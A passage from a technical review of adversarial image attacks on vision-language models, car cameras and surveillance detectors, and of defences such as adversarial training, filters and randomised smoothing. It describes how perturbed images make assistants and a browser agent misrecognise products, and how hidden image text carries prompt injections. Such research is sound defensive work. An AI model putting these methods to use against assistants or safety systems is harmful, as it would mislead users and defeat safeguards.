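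Zhang and colleagues chose sources and targets by hand, although they say their examples are not cherry-picked and they report every pairing in the identity test. Hand-picking is appropriate for showing what an attacker can do, since a real attacker also chooses the material, but it is less useful for estimating how often the attack would work with randomly chosen images.

Results for older attacks also vary widely between studies. Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 42.5% for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the stricter threshold of 0.5. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9% on the same model, even though they used the looser threshold. For FOA-Attack on that model, the rates were 47.4% and 20% respectively. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, however, M-Attack's success rate was lower in the first study (30.9%) than in the second (81%). The studies used different surrogates, prompts and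 samples, and commercial services may change without notice. Nobody has determined which of these factors caused the disagreement.

For the same reason, the studies can't show which company's model is most robust. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of calling historical photographs fake, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to attack of VISTA's three main targets. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was the easiest to attack of the six models Jia and colleagues tested. Part of the difference may come from the task, since asking whether a photograph is genuine prompts a model to examine it critically, whereas asking for a description does not.

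### Visible changes and legible text

The larger tests allowed changes of up to 16 colour levels, twice the limit in the main ETH Zurich experiments. Wang and colleagues report an average PSNR of 28.2 dB for PRAF-Attack, which corresponds to a typical change of about 10 levels. That is roughly four times the typical change in the 40 dB perturbations that defeated the DINOv2 classifier.

Smaller perturbation budgets made the attacks much weaker. The version of VISTA that queries its target succeeded on 82% of pairs for GPT-5 at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, its success rate fell from 70% at 16/255 to no more than 5% at 8/255 and 1% at 4/255. Zhang and colleagues found that almost no identity swaps reached the chosen person at 4/255.

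Even at 8/255, some of the ETH Zurich perturbations were barely noticeable while others were fairly obvious, especially in high-resolution pictures. Perturbations can also contain recognisable traces of the target. When Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and used the text "Elon Musk is smoking" as the target, a figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words appeared in the image. The researchers suggest that perturbations transfer between models because they carry features of the target concept instead of exploiting quirks of one model. If so, attackers may have to accept some visible change to get reliable transfer.

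Text in the source image makes an attack harder because many commercial models read text well. Zhang and colleagues needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 for photographs of medicine boxes. For screenshots of news stories, altering only the photograph failed on every model, so they had to perturb the text as well. Even then, the attack on the arrest story failed when they asked the model what the article said about the person, because it read the headline and looked up the full story.

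PRAF-Attack also performed poorly when the target contained dense text and the source had strong black and white patterns. Wang and colleagues explain that such a target has no clear layout for the early, coarse stages of the attack to match, and that the source's patterns interfere with the perturbation.

A long answer can also expose the attack. Grok 4.2 warned that a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, was unsafe in pregnancy, but in its full explanation it named Roaccutane, a drug the user would not have seen in the picture. When limited to one sentence, it gave only the false warning. Longer reasoning before the answer doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. At the 0.3 threshold, the version of VISTA that never queries its target still succeeded on 81% of pairs for OpenAI's o3 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking.

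### Shopping assistants and browser agents

Zhang and colleagues tested the watch seller's attack on six commercial models. All six recommended a $440 Casio G-Shock over a $50 watch. After the researchers perturbed the picture of the cheaper watch to resemble a Rolex worth about $10,000, all six recommended the cheaper watch.

An attacker can use the same method against a competitor's product. All the models initially chose a $400 Apple Watch over a $280 Samsung watch. Most switched to the Samsung when the Apple Watch's picture was perturbed toward a toy watch made of candy. A budget of 4/255 was enough, although it had been too small for nearly all the identity swaps. Reversing a choice is easier because the model has only two options and doesn't need to recognize the toy in any detail.

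Zhang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent can act for the user. They took a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch, perturbed to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended that product and called it "more premium" than the others.

This is a single example, so it does not establish a success rate. The agent only recommended a product from a prepared screenshot and did not buy anything. In a live shop, the altered picture would also have to remain effective after the site resized and compressed it. The researchers replaced only the picture, so the title and price beside it presumably still described a real smartwatch. A seller of candy watches would have to falsify those too, or hope that the agent gave more weight to the picture than to the text.

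## Physical demonstrations and reported incidents

In the tests on commercial systems, researchers set every pixel of an image file and submitted it to the model. Someone who wants to fool a car or a surveillance camera usually can't do that, because the camera produces the pixels. They can change an object in front of the camera or the light that falls on it.

### From a printed pattern to a camera image

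Printers can't reproduce every colour, and sunlight and shadow alter the ones they can. The camera then adjusts the exposure, removes noise and compresses the picture. Distance also destroys fine detail. If a panel is 100 pixels wide in the image at 10 metres, it is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres, so each pixel averages what was a block of 4 by 4 pixels. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel at 10 metres turns into flat grey at 40 metres.

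The usual remedy is a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many views and looks for a pattern δ that works on average:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log p\left(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x, \delta)\right)\right]$$

Here t is one random combination of distance, angle, lighting and camera noise, T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and p is the probability the model gives the chosen wrong answer. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for each view in a sample and averages them. Suppose three views give gradients of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.3 for the same spot on the pattern. The average is +0.2, so the attacker makes the spot brighter, even though this slightly weakens the attack in the third view. The pattern may still fail in conditions the simulation left out. Physical attackers tend to ignore the small-change rule, because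 a camera would rarely capture a faint pattern clearly enough for the attack to work.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on the cameras and other sensors of self-driving cars. One attack, ShapeShifter, used expectation over transformation to make an object detector mislabel a stop sign. In another, a printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from a detector. Flat patches lose their effect at some angles and distances, so *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) covers the whole vehicle with a computed texture. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) extends the idea to cars with two cameras and reports that the textures caused complete driving software to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

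Other attacks change the lighting instead of the object. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier identified it as an 80 km/h sign. The GhostStripe attack uses LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker appears in the picture as stripes. Retroreflective patches are inconspicuous by day but shine in a car's own headlights at night.

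*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access to the camera. The researchers computed a scratch pattern meant to distort the distances that networks estimate from a single camera's images, and engraved it into a clear acrylic cover for a physical test. The scratches can't be adjusted for each frame, so the same pattern has to work across different images, as a universal perturbation.

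Gupta and Passerone conclude that both camera-based and laser-based systems remain vulnerable. The demonstrations vary in realism, and one relied on a scale model and a driving simulator. Several targeted YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, older models trained only for object detection. The demonstrations are good evidence that a computed pattern can still cause errors after a camera captures it, but weaker evidence about systems built on CLIP or DINOv2.

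### Stripes and false distances

Some physical attacks need no computed perturbation. In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that simple repeating patterns can make stereo cameras misjudge distance. A stereo system finds the same point in the images from two cameras and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift, d, is called the disparity. If f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras, the point's distance is

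$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

To find the disparity, the system compares a patch of one image with patches at various shifts in the other, and picks the shift with the lowest matching cost C. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, a pattern that repeats every s pixels gives many equally good answers:

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns) \quad \text{for any whole number } n$$

Suppose the focal length is 700 pixels and the cameras are 0.12 metres apart. A car 7 metres away then has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the image, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels fit just as well and would put the car at 10.5 or 5.25 metres.

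Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with laser measurements, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h.

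*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test at a controlled site that used a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that a striped fence can cause the same error without any attacker. The problem is therefore one of ordinary safety as well as security.

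Repeating a texture is not always enough to fool a stereo depth network. *DepthVanish* tested a patch filled with a plainly repeated texture and found that it had almost no effect. The network estimated the patch's distance as 7.1 metres, and the true distance was 7. Adding regular gaps between the repeats to form a grid made the attack much stronger. Bhupathiraju and colleagues may have avoided this failure because they based their patterns on how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated.

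*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched among types of pattern instead of adjusting individual pixels, and arrived at a similar design, with repeated blocks and many holes. For the physical test, the researchers placed a patch of this kind and a pixel-optimised one 10 metres in front of a ground vehicle whose cameras were 1.8 metres above the ground, about as high as on an SUV. One of the two networks attacked was MonSter, which combines stereo matching with Depth Anything V2, a depth-estimation foundation model built on DINOv2. A test of the combined system can't separate errors in the foundation model from errors in the matching.

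Used alone, Depth Anything V2 estimates depth from a single image, so stripes can't cause a false match between cameras. But *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found that it and similar models did badly on printed pictures and on scenes replayed on a screen, estimating the depth of the pictured scene instead of the flat surface. An attacker may therefore need only a poster to fool such a model. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested twelve depth networks on 404 real photographs containing illusions of this kind, and the networks were wrong on 33.4% of them overall. A second camera should reveal that a screen is flat, but with cameras 63 millimetres apart, this method could distinguish a flat surface from real depth in only a minority of the photographs.

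### Written words and shrunken images

An even simpler attack on CLIP uses a handwritten label. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed CLIP an apple, which it identified as a Granny Smith with 85.6% confidence. When they attached a label reading "iPod", CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7%. They called this a typographic attack. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, in which visible writing often matches the caption. The researchers found units in the network that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

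Another method exploits the resizing that happens before an image reaches the encoder. If software shrinks a picture by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, it discards 15 of every 16. An attacker can hide a second picture in the pixels that remain, and a person looking at the full-size image will hardly notice it. Xiao and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a picture of sheep that became a picture of a wolf when shrunk. A classifier that labels the shrunken image "wolf" is correct about the image it received. Methods that average neighbouring pixels make the attack harder but don't always prevent it.

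In 2025, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits hid instructions in images so that the text became legible only after the images were shrunk. They showed that commercial AI tools, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, could follow these instructions. In one demonstration, the attack leaked data from a user's calendar.

One way to tell whether an attack is a text attack is to ask if it would also work with the words typed into a document. The Trail of Bits attack would, since the image only delivers an instruction to the language model. It is a prompt injection, as is a photographed card with a sentence addressed to a shopping assistant. The "iPod" label contains no instruction. It changes how CLIP represents the apple, an effect an attacker would otherwise produce with a perturbation. The hidden wolf involves no text. None of these attacks requires a gradient or a surrogate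 model.

### Patterns made to defeat surveillance

Privacy campaigners provide the clearest recent examples of computed patterns being used outside the laboratory. *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (TechSpot, 2026) describes noRecognition, a project by the security professional Bill Swearingen. In August 2026, Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the project's patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a company whose cameras track vehicles for police and private customers. The pattern is meant to stop the software from detecting the car, though the car still appears in the recording.

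Swearingen's system generates a pattern, runs detection software on it, and adjusts the pattern if the software still finds the object. Swearingen says the system has run about 31 million tests and can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms tried so far, including some used in systems associated with Flock. The drive was therefore a transfer attack, from open software to a commercial product. Swearingen said it worked, but one car and one camera are too few to estimate how often it would work in other conditions.

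In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports watching the artist Simon Weckert demonstrate such a shirt. In *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, Carscoops (2025) warns that a driver in Florida could go to jail for using a sticker that defeats number-plate readers. A camera operator would see these people as attackers, though their stated purpose is often privacy rather than theft or fraud.

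### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on adversarial examples had drifted away from what attackers do. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. The phishing attackers' use of cropped or blurred images is consistent with this finding.

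*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still makes this case for systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. It argues that outsiders can't obtain the detector's gradients, query it freely, or change one property of network traffic without affecting others, and that changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. Part of this argument doesn't apply to images, because attackers can download an encoder closely related to the one in a product, send pictures to most commercial assistants as often as they like, and change each pixel independently.

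Attackers can still be methodical without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones instead of following a gradient. Swearingen's trial-and-error search is similar, and investigators who looked only for people using PGD would miss it.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged real-world attacks, drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, along with well-known papers that claimed to be practical. It sorted the cases by what limited their risk. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, to show that it was possible. Gupta and Passerone mention two of the best-known vehicle accidents, a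 fatal Tesla crash in Florida and the Uber vehicle that hit a pedestrian in Arizona, but neither involved an attacker.

The review predates most of today's AI assistants, and a catalogue of published cases can't include attacks that nobody noticed. If a perturbed photograph makes an assistant recommend the wrong watch, the result looks like an ordinary mistake. A company that discovers the cause may have good reasons not to disclose it. The lack of confirmed cases suggests that such attacks were not a common and costly problem by 2023, but it can't show that none took place.

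Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich agree with sceptics that adversarial examples have mostly been a curiosity, and that stickers or other crude methods usually achieve the same ends. But they argue that assistants have given invisible changes a practical use, because the user is looking at the same picture and would notice a crude alteration. The attack depends on users trusting the assistant's answers. Their experiments on commercial assistants show that it is feasible, and their marketplace and fake-news examples suggest plausible motives. These are still demonstrations by researchers, and it remains unclear whether anyone has used the method for profit or propaganda.

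By contrast, people with something to gain have already tried prompt injection on real documents. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers, some in white text or tiny type, telling any AI system used in peer review to give a favourable assessment. Writing them took only a sentence of English. Researchers have also found serious flaws before any known abuse. One, EchoLeak, could have let an attacker extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it in 2025.

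Prompt injection is probably more common than computed perturbation, because it requires less effort and can make an agent take actions as well as misread its input. But the difference may be smaller than it appears in public reports, since a hidden sentence is much easier to find, and to prove deliberate, than a perturbation.

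## Evaluations of defences

A company that can't detect perturbed images can still try to make the perturbations harmless, either by training the encoder to resist them or by altering each image before the encoder processes it. Training the encoder works better against determined attackers, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

### Adversarial training for encoders

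Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used on small classifiers, is a min-max problem. The inner problem is to find the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights once using the results, and repeats. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, estimate that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more computation.

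An encoder has no labels of its own, so the developer has to choose what the training loss measures. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training with numbered classes breaks the match between images and texts that CLIP needs for zero-shot classification, because those labels have no connection to the text encoder. To solve this, Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), which uses the text embeddings of class names as labels. TeCoA trains the image encoder to keep a perturbed photograph of a dog closer to "a photo of a dog" than to the other class names. This improved CLIP's accuracy under attack by an average of more than 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

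Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, pointed out two weaknesses in TeCoA. It uses only the class names in ImageNet, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which depends on an embedding's direction but not its length, while vision-language models use both. Their alternative, FARE, needs no text or labels. If φ is the encoder in training and φ_org is the original CLIP encoder, FARE minimises

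$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \left\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

The attacked image's embedding therefore has to stay near the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this also protects zero-shot classification. If the original embedding has a length of 10 and the attacked image's embedding is 0.5 away, the cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1.

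Both kinds of encoder trained for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under attack with a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, attacked (%) | 13 other datasets, clean (%) | 13 other datasets, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
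| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training. FARE was clearly more accurate on clean images from other datasets. With the larger training budget, it also led TeCoA by half a point under attack, but nearly all of that lead came from one two-class set of medical images. FARE scored about 50% on those images with or without an attack, roughly what it would get by always giving the same answer.

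### The best results so far

Wang and colleagues used adversarial images throughout CLIP's main training instead of fine-tuning an already trained encoder. To save computation, they began with images 112 pixels wide and two PGD steps, and finished with 336 pixels and four steps. The resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, was 74.8% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs and 60.0% accurate under attack at 4/255. The best TeCoA encoder in the same comparison reached 42.5% under attack, but is a smaller model.

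ΔCLIP, an adversarially trained CLIP model, reportedly loses little or no performance on clean images. On one set of unusually difficult photographs, however, it scored 46.1%, while OpenAI's CLIP scored 77.5%. Adversarial training may not be the cause of this gap, because an ordinary CLIP model trained on a different public dataset scored only 46.5%.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of the vision-language model LLaVA around encoders adversarially trained on web-scale image-text data. They attacked the whole model with a budget of 8/255. The captioning figures are CIDEr scores averaged over two datasets, and the question-answering figures are averages over four.

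| Encoder in LLaVA | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Web-scale adversarial training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the connector and language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With a larger encoder of the same type, the captioning score on clean images was 100.0, about the same as with the original CLIP. Attacks reduced it to 44.2.

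Robustness also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each. At 4/255, they succeeded every time when LLaVA used the original CLIP encoder and never when it used the FARE encoder trained at that budget. Malik and colleagues found that at 8/255, targeted attacks largely succeeded against FARE, while their own models suppressed them.

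Wang and colleagues noticed that attacks on their most robust version of LLaVA tended to produce visible writing in the image, much like the "iPod" label that fools CLIP, although the attacks were not designed to do this. A robust encoder may leave fewer hidden patterns to exploit, forcing the attacker to use features that people can also recognise.

### The cost of replacing an encoder

The connector in a vision-language model is trained to map the features of one particular encoder to inputs for the language model. If a developer replaces that encoder with one that produces different features, the connector will map them incorrectly, however robust the new encoder is.

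FARE is designed to avoid this problem. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder with it without retraining anything else. The captioning score on one dataset fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with FARE, and to 88.3 with TeCoA. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell proportionally more with FARE, from 37.1% to 27.6%. FARE also protected LLaVA from attacks computed on OpenFlamingo, which uses the same original CLIP encoder but a different connector and language model. On those images, LLaVA's captioning score was 25.5 with the original encoder and 108.8 with FARE. An attacker could respond by using FARE as the surrogate, since its weights are public.

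Malik and colleagues argue that having to stay close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust an encoder can become. A developer who drops this requirement must retrain the connector on image-text pairs, then train the connector and language model further on instructions and answers. A company could do this when training its next model, but a customer who rents access to a finished model can't.

Malik and colleagues devised a low-compute test to run before this retraining. They fitted a linear map from a new encoder's features to CLIP's embeddings, then measured zero-shot accuracy under attack. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did poorly. LLaVA with one of these encoders had an average captioning score of 54.3 on clean images and 7.3 under attack.

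Adversarially training the rest of the model can't make up for a fragile encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA this way with the original CLIP as its encoder, its clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under attack was zero. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the resulting model failed completely. A plausible reason is that the perturbed features contain too little information about the image for the language model to learn from. With a robust encoder, keeping the encoder frozen during this training worked better than updating it, which lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

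Retraining the whole encoder may be unnecessary. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, replaced parts of the original CLIP with the corresponding parts of FARE, starting at the input. Replacing only the layer that turns patches into vectors raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0% on one dataset, and also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%. In FARE, the patch layer weakens fine detail, which includes much of a typical perturbation, and attention in the first block hardly depends on the picture.

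Nie and colleagues imitated both effects with a slight blur and a fixed pattern inserted into the first block, without changing CLIP's weights. Averaged over 16 datasets, their method was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than FARE on clean images and 4.4 points more accurate under attack, and it used 1/640 as many training images.

### Secret tokens and image filters

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, also left the encoder's weights unchanged but added ten learned vectors to the sequence of patches that DINOv2 processes. Training, which needs only 1,600 images, adjusts these vectors so that DINOv2's features for both a clean image and its attacked copy stay close to the original features of the clean image. For the largest DINOv2 model, accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs rose from 0.3% to 63.1%, and accuracy on clean ones changed from 85.2% to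 85.6%. For the smallest, accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 31.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.5%.

Filters change the image rather than the encoder. Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old technique for producing images with few colours, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels. With three levels (0, 128 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 128, and dithering lowers the neighbours by a total of 28 to compensate. This preserves overall brightness but disrupts the exact pattern of the attacker's small changes. *Dithering Defense* then blurs the image to smooth out the speckles.

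Diffusion denoising adds random noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier built on the small DINOv2 model when attackers do not account for the denoising. The perturbation budget is 3/255, well below the usual 8/255. SIA, the stronger attack, computes perturbations designed to keep working when the image is changed in many ways.

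| Filter | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under SIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Diffusion, low noise | 95.5 | 46.3 | 2.2 |
| Blur alone | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 |
| Dithering to three levels, then blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 |
| Diffusion, high noise | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 |

JPEG compression looks moderately useful against PGD but is nearly useless against SIA. Dithering with blur matched high-noise diffusion under attack and lost much less accuracy on clean images, though blur alone provided most of the protection. In the vision-language model PaliGemma, dithering to three levels raised accuracy on questions about numbers from 32.4% to 55.9% under SIA, but lowered it from 72.7% to 62.9% on clean images.

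High-noise diffusion can remove part of the picture along with the perturbation. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph in which it erased the boat that the system was supposed to outline. High-noise diffusion also reduced performance on clean images by 14% to 33% in classification, segmentation and retrieval. The worst loss was in depth estimation, where the largest model's average error rose by 57%, from 0.42 to 0.66. Low-noise diffusion caused almost no loss, but it failed against an attack designed for it, which included a similar denoising step when calculating the perturbation.

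Jia and colleagues tested filters on six commercial models, using their own targeted attack and 100 pairs of images per model.

| Filter | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression | 80.3 |
| Fewer colour levels (16 per channel) | 77.8 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7 |
| ComDefend, a learned filter | 61.8 |
| Median of each 3 by 3 block of pixels | 60.5 |
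| DISCO, a learned purifier | 58.7 |

The simple median filter worked nearly as well as DISCO, the best purifier tested, but most attacks still succeeded against either. DISCO did better against an older attack, M-Attack-v2, lowering its success rate from 63.8% to 29.7%. A company that tested only the older attack would therefore have overestimated its protection. None of these attacks was designed to get past either defence.

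### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can make harmful perturbations rarer or only harder to find. For example, rounding colour values to three levels turns both 60 and 61 into 0, so the gradient at 60 is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But 64 becomes 128, so the harmful change still exists even though ordinary PGD can't find it.

If a defence includes a rounding step that blocks the gradient, an informed attacker can recover an approximate gradient by treating that step as if it passed every change through unaltered. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as physical attackers do with different camera views. A test that omits such adjustments measures how well the defence resists attackers who don't know about it. Some attackers won't know, but defenders can't count on that, because details leak and attackers can make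 informed guesses.

Robustness tokens have passed only this weaker test. Pulfer and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker has DINOv2's weights, but the attacker computes the perturbations without the secret tokens. They acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens, which takes fewer than 200 steps, and use them to strengthen the attack.

*Dithering Defense* tested attackers who knew about the defence, and their best attempt lowered accuracy with dithering and blur from 79.6% to 77.3%. The small drop is encouraging, but half of the ten settings tried did worse than the attack that ignored the defence. One setting barely worked even with no defence, leaving accuracy at 91.6%. Informed attackers can still use the simpler attack, so they should never do worse, and these failures suggest a poor search. The informed attack also simulated the dithering but apparently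 not the blur, which has an exact gradient that an attacker could easily use.

The evidence for high-noise diffusion has a similar problem. When Belousov and colleagues used high-noise denoising at every step of the attack, the resulting images were harmless even to an undefended system. They drew noise only once per step, so an attacker who averaged over many draws might do better.

Malik and colleagues tested random noise as a defence for LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. The noise raised LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over noisy copies. It also moved the attacked image's features back towards those of the clean image, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. But the researchers say the benefit does not extend to attackers with full knowledge of the defence, and recommend noise only against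 attackers without that knowledge.

Adversarial training has an advantage in evaluations because it doesn't depend on keeping anything secret from the attacker, who in the main tests has all the weights and follows exact gradients. The measured robustness still depends on the strength of the attack. LLaVA with FARE had an average captioning score of 39.0 under a single automated PGD attack at 8/255, but 13.0 under a stronger sequence of attacks at the same budget. Schlarmann and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 10,000 steps because attacks with 500 steps were much less successful and would have made LLaVA look safer than it was.

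### Guarantees from random noise

A stronger attack could overturn any of these results. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The best-known way to obtain one for a large network is randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote.

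Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability p_A on a noisy copy, and the runner-up has probability p_B. The vote then stays the same for every perturbation whose length is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee works because a perturbation only moves the centre of a wide cloud of noisy images, and most of the cloud still overlaps with the original one. If there are only two labels, a perturbation of length d can lower the winner's probability to no less than

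$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius R for two labels. In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

The certified radius R is small for images of ordinary size. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical size of about 64 colour levels. If a label gets 90% of the votes against one rival, R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 8/255 has a length of 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2, about 38 times the radius. If every value changes equally, the certificate covers a change of only about a fifth of a colour level per value. To cover the full 8/255 with 99% of the votes, σ would have to be about 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white, which would make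 any picture unrecognisable.

Researchers originally proposed diffusion denoising to make randomized smoothing more practical, since a classifier is more accurate on denoised copies of an image than on noisy ones. The guarantee still depends on a vote across many copies, so the procedure Belousov and colleagues describe, which denoises one copy and uses the result, provides no certificate.

A vote also requires answers that can be counted. An embedding is a list of continuous numbers, so no two noisy copies give exactly the same one. The defender could average the embeddings instead and limit how far the average can move. If each embedding has length 1, the limit is

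$$2\left(2\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right)$$

With d = 0.32 and σ = 0.25, the limit on the distance between the embeddings is about 0.96. Two embeddings of length 1 that far apart have a cosine similarity of only 0.54, so they could easily represent different subjects. Even a tighter limit would not guarantee the final answer unless the defender also knew how sensitive the head was to changes in the embedding. The defender could smooth the encoder and head together, but would then need a separate certificate for each head.

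Smoothing is also harder to apply to open-ended answers. One noisy copy might produce "a dog on a sofa" and another "a puppy lying on a couch", so counting exact wordings might produce no clear winner. Grouping answers by meaning requires another rule or model, and the certificate would cover only the group. If "a watch" and "a Rolex" fell into the same group, the guarantee would not protect against the watch seller. Smoothing works better for questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, but running a large language model on many noisy copies takes a lot of compute.

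### Language-model defences and misperception

Language model developers mostly rely on defences that deal with requests, instructions and answers. The table compares how these defences and robust encoders apply to a planted instruction and to a photograph that a model misperceives.

| Defence | Planted instruction | Misperceived photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Helps if the instruction asks for something harmful | Helps only if the topic is off limits, such as naming people |
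| Text classifier on inputs and answers | Can detect suspicious text or a harmful answer | Rarely helps, because the question and answer both look ordinary |
| Separating instructions from data | Targets the cause directly | Doesn't help, because the photograph contains no instruction |
| Robust vision encoder | Doesn't help with legible text | Helps within the perturbation budget |

An AI shop assistant that misperceives a watch needs a defence that works on the image or the encoder. A separate source of information, such as a product number that the seller can't change, could also expose the mistake.

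When an altered image is meant to override a model's behaviour, a text classifier can still block the harmful answer, and a robust encoder can weaken the image's influence. Schlarmann and colleagues found that robust encoders substantially reduced harmful output from LLaVA under one such attack, but warned that their preliminary test might overestimate the protection.

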